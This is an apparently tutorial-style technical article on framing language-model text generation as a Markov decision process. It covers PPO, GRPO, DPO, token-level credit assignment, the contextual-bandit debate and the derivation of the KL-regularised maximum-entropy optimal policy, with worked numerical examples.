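# Text generation as a Markov decision process, and maximum-entropy actor-critic training of language models

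## What is being trained, and with what signal?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a choice that depends on all the text before it, so a finished answer results from hundreds or thousands of successive choices. Reinforcement learning is a way to train systems that make such sequences of choices. The system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to act in ways that scored well. This is now a standard late stage in training language models. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards the system for keeping its choices varied, and soft actor-critic is its best-known algorithm. Both come from work on tasks such as robot control. Applying them to text means treating the language model as the system that acts and each token as an action.

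### From logits to text

At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so every token has a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

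Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 6 has written "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 =", and only the tokens 42, 48 and 36 could come next, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the model will write a wrong token about one time in three. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

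### What a model can do before reinforcement learning

Pretraining first sets the logits by adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model knows a great deal and can continue almost any passage, but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' outputs for the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

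Supervised fine-tuning is the first of those later stages. It uses the same next-token objective on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, but computes the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. The resulting model responds like an assistant, but it has learned to imitate particular texts token by token. Fine-tuning cannot directly use the information that one complete answer was better than another, or that a program failed its tests. Yang and colleagues turn to reinforcement learning for this reason, noting that the evaluation arrives late and covers the whole output, and that the model has to discover for itself which sequences score highly.

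### One prompt, one response

In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, s, and the next token is the action, a. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and here it is the language model. The reward, r, is the score. In the multiplication example, it could be 1 if the response ends with 102 and 0 otherwise. This reward is given at the final token, and the reward for every earlier token is 0.

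The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the response. Many applications of reinforcement learning shrink later rewards by a discount factor. According to Lambert, virtually all reinforcement learning on language models omits discounting, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no good reason to give its early tokens less weight. If the only reward comes at the end, the return from any point in the response equals that reward.

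Three further quantities describe how well things are going partway through:

- The value, V(s), is the return to expect on average from state s if the current policy carries on writing.
- The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the state's average.

Suppose the model reaches 102 in 90% of its continuations after writing 42, and in only 10% after writing 48 or 36, because it occasionally corrects the slip later on. The Q-values are then 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Weighting them by the probabilities gives V = 0.63. The advantage of 42 is about +0.27, and that of either wrong token about −0.53. A basic policy-gradient update moves the parameters in proportion to A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s), where the ∇ term is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. A positive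 advantage therefore raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. (Maximum-entropy methods use "soft" versions of V and Q, which count entropy or KL terms as part of the future reward.)

The trainer has to estimate the figures 0.9 and 0.1. In actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions, and a separate critic estimates how good states or actions are. For language models, the critic is typically another large network that outputs a single number.

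There are two broad ways to train the critic. One is to wait until the response ends and train the estimate for "7 × 6 =" towards the final reward. That target is right on average but noisy, because hundreds of later tokens also affected whether the answer was correct. The other is bootstrapping, which trains an estimate towards another estimate made later in the same response. If the next token was 42 and the critic's estimate for the resulting state is 0.9, then 0.9 becomes the target. This target is less noisy and is available immediately, but if the later estimate is wrong, the error spreads to earlier ones.

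Methods also differ in whose responses they learn from. An on-policy method learns only from responses the current model has just written, and discards them after a few updates. An off-policy method can also use older responses or those from another model. Reusing responses saves time because generation is slow. Lambert describes problems where each answer runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens and generating the answers is the main bottleneck.

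Old responses are difficult to use because they show what a different policy would do. The usual correction is an importance weight, the ratio of a response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. These weights can become very large for long responses because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. If the current model makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the old model did, the response's weight is 1.05^100, or about 131. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a few responses with very large weights can then dominate a batch.

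### Where the reward comes from

The older source of reward is human preference. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model that outputs a single score, to predict those choices. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for this approach, used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons.

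The other source is an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training with these rewards led to many "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early example. Some developers also prompt a language model to score answers that no simple program can check.

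A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well without being good. Excessive length is a common example. A check is harder to exploit, but it exists only for certain tasks and typically reduces a long piece of work to a single pass or fail.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Partly because of that pressure, trainers often add terms to the reward that depend on the policy's probabilities themselves. Two measures do most of this work. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

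H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

It is zero when the two are identical. The table compares three other policies with the three-token example, which is the reference. The values use natural logarithms.

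| Policy | 42 | 48 | 36 | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Even | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| Reversed | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.83 | 1.15 |

The reversed policy favours the reference model's least likely token, but it has exactly the same entropy as the reference because entropy does not depend on which tokens hold the probability. KL divergence does, and its value for the reversed policy is by far the largest in the table.

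A KL penalty, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, whereas an entropy bonus, weighted by α, rewards it for keeping its probability spread out. The entropy bonus doesn't involve the reference model. Alone, it would favour the policy that gives every option equal probability, under which the model writes a wrong product two times in three.

The size of the weight β matters as much as the choice of term. Moving from the reference to the sharpened policy raises the chance of a correct final answer from 0.63 to 0.85, a gain of 0.22. The KL penalty offsets only 0.02 of this gain when β = 0.1, but almost all of it when β = 1, so the objective is then barely higher for the sharpened policy than for the reference.

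### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three training methods are the usual points of comparison. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method whose critic predicts a value at every token, so each token gets its own advantage. PPO divides each token's new probability by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, the token no longer contributes to the policy update. If the limit is 20%, the jump from 0.665 to 0.936 in the table, a ratio of 1.41, is already past it.

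The DeepSeekMath paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on stored pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a reward model or a cycle of generating and scoring responses. It adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using the reference model's probabilities as the baseline.

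### Which tokens earned the reward?

The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, and responses have become very long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites about 500 tokens for a school-level maths problem, an average of around 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 competition paper, and about 131,000 in one set-up where models fixed software over some 64 rounds of action. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which of those tokens deserve the credit or the blame. GRPO gives them all the same share, a crude method that Zhang judges to work tolerably well on shorter responses. This can also reward mistakes. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query in which only the selected column was wrong, yet a relative of GRPO that combines several rewards credited the whole query. A good critic would avoid this, because its estimated value would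 drop at the token where the response went wrong. But the critic has to value every partial text the model might produce, which Han and Hu describe as often difficult, and a critic that is a full-sized language model also uses a lot of memory. Much of the interest in maximum-entropy methods for text comes from the hope of getting token-by-token values with less computation and memory, possibly from the logits that the language model already computes.

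## What are the states, actions and transitions when a model writes text?

To value a single token, a trainer has to define the situation in which the model chose it and the situation it led to. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next.

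### The token-level definition

The states and actions introduced earlier fit this framework directly. Han and Hu give a formal definition that most other work shares:

- The initial state, s₀, is the prompt, which the trainer draws from a training set.
- Each later state is the prompt followed by all the tokens written so far: sₜ = (prompt, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).
- The action, aₜ, is the next token. The model can choose any token in the vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token.
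- The transition appends the action to the state, with probability 1: sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ).
- The response ends when the model chooses the end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. Formally, the process then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0.
- Rewards and discounting are as before: the only reward is the score at the last step, and the discount factor is 1.

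The length limit needs no extra bookkeeping, because a state that contains every token also determines how many there are.

When a model writes text, it usually decides when the episode ends, whereas in most reinforcement learning problems the environment does. Yang and colleagues note that the episode's length therefore depends on the policy, and that a discount factor below 1 would favour short responses. With a factor of 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end of a 100-token response is worth 0.91 at the first token, but at the end of a 1,000-token response it is worth only 0.37. Few trainers have tried discounting to control length.

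### A six-token response

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model writes "60 + 42 = 102" and stops. The reward is again 1 for an answer of 102. The table lists every step, with invented values for a model that answers this prompt correctly 70% of the time.

| Step | State | Value of state | Action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | prompt | 0.70 | 60 | 0 | +0.05 |
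| 1 | prompt, 60 | 0.75 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | prompt, 60 + | 0.75 | 42 | 0 | +0.23 |
| 3 | prompt, 60 + 42 | 0.98 | = | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | prompt, 60 + 42 = | 0.98 | 102 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 5 | prompt, 60 + 42 = 102 | 1.00 | end of sequence | 1 | 0 |

The last column follows from the others. Because each action leads to exactly one next state, the Q-value of a token is its reward plus the value of the state it produces:

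Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁).

The advantage is therefore the reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. Most of the credit goes to 42, the token that determined whether the answer would be right. If the model had written 48 instead and could rarely recover, the value might have fallen from 0.75 to 0.05, an advantage of −0.70.

The six advantages add up to 0.30, which is the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The advantages of any response add up to this difference, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. Good token-level credit divides that total among the tokens. GRPO, before it scales by the standard deviation, would give about 0.30 to each of the six tokens.

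A trainer can't fill in such a table for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible states for this one prompt grows 100,000-fold at each step and reaches 10²⁵ by step 5.

### Every state has only one past

The Markov condition holds trivially for text because each state contains the prompt and every token so far. In other applications, the condition is useful because it lets the learner discard the past. For example, a robot arm can reach the same joint positions, and therefore the same state, through many different movements. In text, two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls such processes history-injective. The text states form a tree with the prompt at the root.

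Because the state includes all the text so far, text generation loses one of the main attractions of learning from stored experience. Suppose one route through a maze starts well and ends badly, another starts badly and ends well, and both pass through the same junction. A value-based method can combine the good start with the good finish without having seen them together, because the junction's value doesn't depend on how the learner reached it. Now suppose one response reaches "60 + 42" by sound working and then adds wrongly, while another reaches it by a lucky guess and adds correctly. These are two different states because the text before "60 + 42" differs. Two responses have exactly the same state only where they share a prefix. A neural network will often treat similar texts similarly, so some of the value learned from the second response may carry over to the first, but the decision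 process doesn't guarantee this.

Trainers can deliberately create states from which several responses branch. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a method that keeps the beginning of a response and samples several new continuations from it. A trainer can return to exactly the same state by feeding the same text back in. Even without this method, responses in a GRPO group very often begin with the same tokens, according to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025).

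The tree has an advantage for off-policy learning. PPO corrects for the change in the probability of each action since the old policy wrote the response, but ignores the change in the probability of reaching the state where the model took that action. For a robot, the ignored factor would require a sum over every path to the state. In a tree there is only one path, so, as Siboni shows, the factor is exactly

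d_new(sₜ) / d_old(sₜ) = ∏ᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ π_new(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where d is the probability of reaching the state. PPO already computes all of these ratios. As with any long importance weight, though, the variance of the product grows exponentially with length. In a toy problem with four tokens and six steps, where Siboni could calculate everything exactly, PPO's update had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient (1 would mean the same direction). The full correction removed the bias but had about ten times the variance. Raising the product to the power 0.25 was a good compromise, with a cosine of 0.53 and an error about a third lower than PPO's. On scheduling problems, a short period of partial correction at the start sped up learning, but correction throughout training did nothing or did harm.

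### Earlier rewards, larger actions and text from outside

In the simplest version of this description, all the randomness lies in the policy and the only reward comes at the end. Many training set-ups differ from this version.

The reward is the easiest part to change. A process reward model scores individual steps of a solution, so in the example it might reward 42 as soon as it appears. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can then learn to imitate the surface of careful reasoning, with the right connecting words but little substance. A KL penalty also adds a reward at every token, even when the task itself gives only a single final score. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes the usual PPO setup, which subtracts β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) from the reward at each step.

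Distillation has no final score. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same states and transitions, but the reward for each token is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability a stronger "teacher" model gives the token, divided by the probability the student gives it. If the student gives 48 a probability of 0.245 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward for writing 48 is −5.5. The reward has no lower limit, which makes training unstable, so the method mixes some of the student's probabilities into the teacher's. An equal mixture would change the reward in this example to −0.69.

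An action can also be longer than a token, such as a whole reasoning step, a command or a turn in a conversation. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household agent choosing between three commands that differ only in their last token, one of which is "Walk to kitchen". An update that makes the whole command more likely doesn't determine how much of the change goes to "kitchen", the only token that distinguishes it from the other two. Another difficulty is the number of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, picking a three-token command as a single action is one choice among 10¹⁵, whereas picking it token by token takes three choices among 100,000. Some methods use units of intermediate length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes SPO, which cuts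 a response into segments and gives each its own advantage.

Moving between commands and tokens is safe only if the discount is handled with care. Interactive tasks often use one so that the agent prefers to finish in fewer steps. Wen and colleagues show that applying it to every token changes which behaviour is best. At 0.99 per token, the reward for a 50-token command is worth only 61% as much at the command's first token, so the agent would avoid long commands even when they do more good. The two descriptions have the same optimum when the discount within a command is 1, and their method accordingly discounts only between commands. (The next section proves a related result for whole responses under the maximum-entropy objective.)

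Text from outside the model makes some transitions random. When a model calls a search engine or finishes its turn in a conversation, the next state adds the search result or the user's reply to the model's own tokens, and the model can't predict that text with certainty. The Q-value of the last token before a search is therefore an average over the possible results, weighted by their probability. If a search has a 60% chance of returning a useful result, which leads to a value of 0.9, and otherwise leads to a value of 0.3, the query has a value of 0.66. Training on the 0.9 that follows a useful result as if it were the query's value would overestimate the query.

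Tokens from outside the model, such as search results, are part of the state but are not actions, so a policy-gradient update should contain no term for them. The states still form a tree, because a transcript records each random outcome, and Siboni points out that branches never rejoin when the state does this. The exact correction also still holds, because the probability of each search result given the query is the same under the old and new policies, so it cancels out of the ratio.

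### Is it only a contextual bandit?

A contextual bandit is a simpler problem, in which the learner sees a context, chooses one option (called an "arm"), receives a reward and starts over. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that ordinary language-model training is a bandit problem presented as something more complex. In their view, the prompt is the context, the complete response is the arm, and writing the tokens one by one is only how the model constructs that arm.

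They trace this to two assumptions. One is that the state is nothing more than the list of past actions. The other is that every token in a response receives the same credit. From these they derive a simpler form of GRPO:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which other studies found to matter little.
2. Assume that the probability ratios stay inside the clipping range.
3. Because every token in response i has the same advantage, Aᵢ, move it outside the sum over tokens.
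4. Divide the responses into correct and incorrect ones, which have positive and negative advantages respectively.

The update is then

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ|sᵢₜ),

where G is the number of responses in the group, |yᵢ| is the length of response i and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by the old one. Apart from the weights, this is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output: it makes every token of a correct response more likely and every token of an incorrect one less likely. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's weights depend on the success rate. If a quarter of the responses are correct, the advantages are +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones. The filtered method weights the two kinds equally.

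They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of problems solved. The MATH-500 row shows how a model trained on GSM8K did on a harder set of problems.

| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered, correct responses only | Filtered, correct and incorrect |
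|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 34.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

On GSM8K, the two-sided filtered method is about as good as GRPO. This was also true with two larger models, where it scored 83.7% and 91.5% against GRPO's 82.4% and 92.1%, with PPO close behind both times. Results on the other tests varied more. GRPO was 5.5 points better on Countdown with the 1.5B model. On MATH-500 with the 3B model, GRPO was 15 points worse and fell below the 40.8% that the model scored before training. It is fair to call the methods "comparable" on school-level maths, but generous to do so for the whole set of tests.

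The study also offers an explanation for why responses grow longer during training. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so an incorrect response with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. On Countdown, incorrect responses became much longer under GRPO and the two-sided filtered method, but not when training used only correct responses. This is good evidence against treating length as a sign of deeper reasoning. The incentive to write longer incorrect responses comes from the division by length. Describing generation token by token and giving every token in a response the same credit are not enough to create it, since a variant called Dr. GRPO does both and removes the incentive by omitting the division.

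The label "supervised" also needs some care because, as *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out, the filtered methods draw new responses from the current policy at every iteration. A procedure that samples from its own policy, scores the results, raises the probability of the good ones and lowers that of the bad ones is a policy-gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1. The equivalence is as good a reason to call the filtered methods reinforcement learning as it is to call the policy-gradient methods supervised learning.

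### When tokens receive different credit

Step 3 of the derivation works only if all the tokens in a response have the same advantage. Suppose the model writes "60 + 48 = 108". With the values used earlier, 60 has an advantage of +0.05 and 48 has an advantage of −0.70, so a token-level update makes 60 more likely and 48 less likely. A filter that accepts or rejects whole responses can't do both. The equivalence with filtered fine-tuning therefore fails, and so does the claim that training needs no advantage estimates beyond a judgment of the answer.

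Treating the history as the state is not enough by itself to support the argument. A program that solves a Rubik's cube could store its state as the list of turns made so far. Its states would form a tree and its reward would come at the end, but some turns would still be better than others. A bandit learner ignores these differences between turns, which exist even when the state is the full history.

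Giving every token equal credit is less crude than it looks, because an update averages over many responses. Han and Hu set out a standard result: replacing each token's advantage with the final reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the policy gradient is unmodified, without GRPO's division by length or by the standard deviation. Token-level credit is therefore a way to pursue the same objective with less noise. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that opposing updates to tokens shared by correct and incorrect responses, such as "60 +", largely cancel, so the remaining update falls on tokens specific to the correct ones. The hypothesis explains the otherwise odd finding that correct and incorrect responses contain similar proportions of tokens that training made more likely. Cancellation presumably works less well when the sampled responses are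 very long, because they are likely to have less in common. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that equal credit is justified for single-turn tasks whose rewards vary widely at the start, but fails for multi-step reasoning.

The objection should not apply to PPO, since its critic values every state separately. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 maths problems, estimating the true value of each partial solution from 20 fresh continuations. Using the group's average reward as the value of every state, as GRPO in effect does, gave an average error of 0.164. A trained PPO critic had an error of 0.161 on problems it had not seen. Its estimates were almost the same as the group average, so the tokens received nearly equal credit. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter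 model, and a larger critic might do better. Still, it suggests that the bandit description fits much current training, including some meant to avoid it.

One of their alternatives, Numca, merges branches of the tree. It treats two partial responses as the same state if they contain the same numbers, and values that state at the average final reward of all the responses that passed through it. Every solution that has produced 60 and 42 then contributes to the same estimate, whatever its wording. This reduced the error to 0.136. A maths model trained with these values scored 76.0% on MATH-500, against 74.6% with GRPO, but did slightly worse on a set of competition problems. The rule is rough, since it doesn't distinguish 60 + 42 from 60 − 42, and it had no advantage over the group average on science questions. A second method, Hista, compares the model's internal representations instead of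 numbers.

*GRPO-λ* (2025) also spreads credit unevenly across tokens, without a critic. It reports an average improvement over GRPO of more than 3 points on five maths tests, and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The experiments in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) help show how far a trainer can get with the bandit description alone. They began with a bare method that used one response per prompt, 32 prompts per batch, and the raw reward of 0 or 1 in place of an advantage. An incorrect response contributes nothing to the reward term, so this is close to filtered fine-tuning on correct responses alone. The usual refinements were then added, in tests with three small models on two maths datasets.

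| Change | Effect on test accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Bare method, compared with no training | 0 to +60 |
| Add GRPO's advantage | 0 to +10 |
| Raise responses per prompt from 1 to 64 | +4 to +17 |
| Raise batch size from 32 to 128 prompts | −2 to +5 |

In the first row, the same model had both the largest gain, 60 points, and the smallest, zero, on different datasets. The choice of model and data mattered more than any of the refinements, and the advantage function, which many papers focus on, added little. But every version gave all the tokens in a response the same credit, and no response was longer than 1,024 tokens, so we can learn little from these results about what token-level credit could add, especially in responses many times that length.

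### Replacing the history with a compact state

Yuan and Xie object to the other assumption, that the state must be the whole history. They begin with a "combination lock" of ten positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. A small network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. One that received the list of past actions had not reached the end after 800,000 steps.

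They then trained language models on three grid puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid subject to inequality signs). After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle. One version received the starting board and the moves so far, the "Markov" version received only the current board, and an intermediate version received every board and every move. The real puzzle environment updated the board during training. At test time, a separate language model trained to predict the next board did this instead. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for Qwen3-4B.

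| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and all moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and all moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Most of the improvement on Sokoban and Futoshiki comes from showing the model the boards, but removing the history also helps considerably. On puzzles harder than those in training, the Markov version succeeded in 31.6% of Sokoban attempts and 42.6% of Futoshiki attempts, while the moves-only version never succeeded.

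Yuan and Xie's theory explains why a shorter state could help. With four possible moves, there are about a million different histories after ten moves, and many lead to the same board. A learner that treats them separately has to learn from examples that they are equivalent. In their bounds, the shortfall from the best policy is larger when the current policy poorly covers the situations the best policy would visit. These situations are boards for the Markov learner, but for the moves-only learner they are histories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. The Markov learner's bound has an added error of 2H³ε, where ε is the chance that the predicted next board is wrong. For a 100-step task with a maximum reward of 1 per step, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the predictor errs less than once in 20,000 steps.

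In a further experiment, Yuan and Xie tried to separate the effect of the state from that of credit assignment. They replaced GRPO's equal credit with the exact advantage of each move, which they could calculate for these puzzles, and left out the supervised stage. The moves-only Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki attempts, against 64.8% for the Markov version, a gap of 10 points, down from 75. Much of the original gap on Futoshiki therefore seems to have come from poor credit assignment. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku, however, exact credit still left a gap of more than 50 points (28.9% against 83.4%). Both assumptions that Samineni and colleagues identified can matter, and their relative importance depends on the model and the task.

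These results don't transfer directly to ordinary reasoning models, because the models in the experiments had to output each move without writing any reasoning first. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because models that were free to reason often wrote out future boards, which put something like a compact state into their history. The puzzles also have an obvious compact state. Yuan and Xie suggest equivalents for other work, such as the current version of a program, the lemmas proved so far or the latest draft of an answer. For an open-ended conversation, it is much harder to say what can safely be thrown away.

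*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) leaves that decision to the model. Its method, Delethink, clears the context after each chunk of, for example, 8,000 tokens and carries over only a short piece of text, such as the chunk's last few tokens. The model has to learn to write whatever it will need into that piece. Because the state stops growing, the compute needed for a long line of reasoning grows in proportion to its length, rather than with the square of its length as in standard attention. Branches of the tree can also rejoin, since two lines of reasoning on the same problem continue from the same state if they carry over identical text.

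## What does the maximum-entropy objective ask for, and what policy solves it?

So far, the value of a partial response has been the expected reward. Maximum-entropy methods also include the policy's own probabilities in this value, for the next token and every later one. This changes which tokens are worth writing and leads to a formula that links the best policy to the values at every step.

### Reward minus a charge on every token

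The objective is to find the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) ) ],

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π writes to them. This is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, summed over the tokens.

Over a whole response, the log-ratios add up to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt and y the response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the penalty over states therefore equals a single penalty over complete trajectories if the discount factor is 1. With a smaller factor, a late departure from the reference model would incur a smaller penalty than an early one.

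Because the penalties add up over the response, a token's value has to include the penalties that follow it. Some implementations leave out these later terms. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of adding entropy to PPO on three simulated robots. A common shortcut rewards entropy only in the current state, so an action gets no credit for leading to states where the policy can stay varied. Counting the entropy of every later step raised the average score from 3,292 to 4,994 on one robot and from 2,696 to 3,105 on another, and made no clear difference on the third. Scores varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence for the full version. In language-model training, when PPO includes the penalty in the reward, an early token's advantage reflects later penalties, whereas GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately, so its advantages leave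 them out.

### The penalty as an entropy bonus and a changed reward

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the charge splits into two parts:

−β log(π/π_ref) = −β log π + β log π_ref.

The average of −log π is the entropy. The objective is then

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward changed to r + β log π_ref. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) writes the standard objective for training on human feedback in this form, and *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) uses the same step to treat the KL penalty and entropy regularisation as equivalent.

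In the earlier multiplication example, the reference model assigned probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the tokens 42, 48 and 36. With β = 0.1, the added rewards are −0.04, −0.14 and −0.24. Alone, these rewards would push the policy to write 42 every time, since it has the smallest penalty. The entropy term pushes towards equal probabilities. If the three tokens earn the same task reward, the two effects balance exactly at the reference model's probabilities.

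Pure maximum-entropy learning is the case where the reference gives all n tokens the same probability. The added reward is then −β log n for every token, which has no bearing on which token to pick. For responses of a fixed length, it is a constant and drops out. Text usually has no fixed length, and there the constant matters: with 100,000 tokens and β = 0.1, it is a charge of 1.15 per token. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference includes this charge, while a bare entropy bonus omits it and so pays the policy to keep writing. (A later section covers what that bonus does to text.)

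The entropy and log π_ref terms don't need equal weights. If a trainer adds an entropy bonus with weight α to the KL penalty with weight β, the entropy has a total weight of α + β, but log π_ref still has a weight of β. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α + β)) · exp(R/(α + β)), where R is the total reward of the response. The exponent on π_ref is below 1, so it flattens the reference model's preferences.

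The idea predates language models. In *Soft Q(λ)*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) trace penalties of this kind to Kappen's 2005 and Todorov's 2006 work on optimal control. Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy in 2008 to infer rewards from observed behaviour, and Ziebart's 2010 thesis developed the principle further. Haarnoja and colleagues then applied the principle to deep neural networks in soft Q-learning (2017) and soft actor-critic (2018).

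### Solving from the last token backwards

Suppose only one token remains. Write q(a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) for the changed reward of each option. The policy has to maximise

Σ π(a) (q(a) − β log π(a)).

Define V = β log Σ exp(q(a)/β) and p(a) = exp((q(a) − V)/β). The p(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they form a policy. By construction q(a) = V + β log p(a), and substituting this into the sum gives

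V − β KL(π‖p).

This is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is p and the best score is V. Zhang (2026) uses the same identity in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, while *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives the result with a Lagrange multiplier.

One token earlier, the choice has the same form, except that each option also leads to a state whose best score is now known. Adding that score to q(a) gives the soft Q-value, and the argument repeats all the way back to the prompt. The full solution is

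- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)
- V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)
- π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

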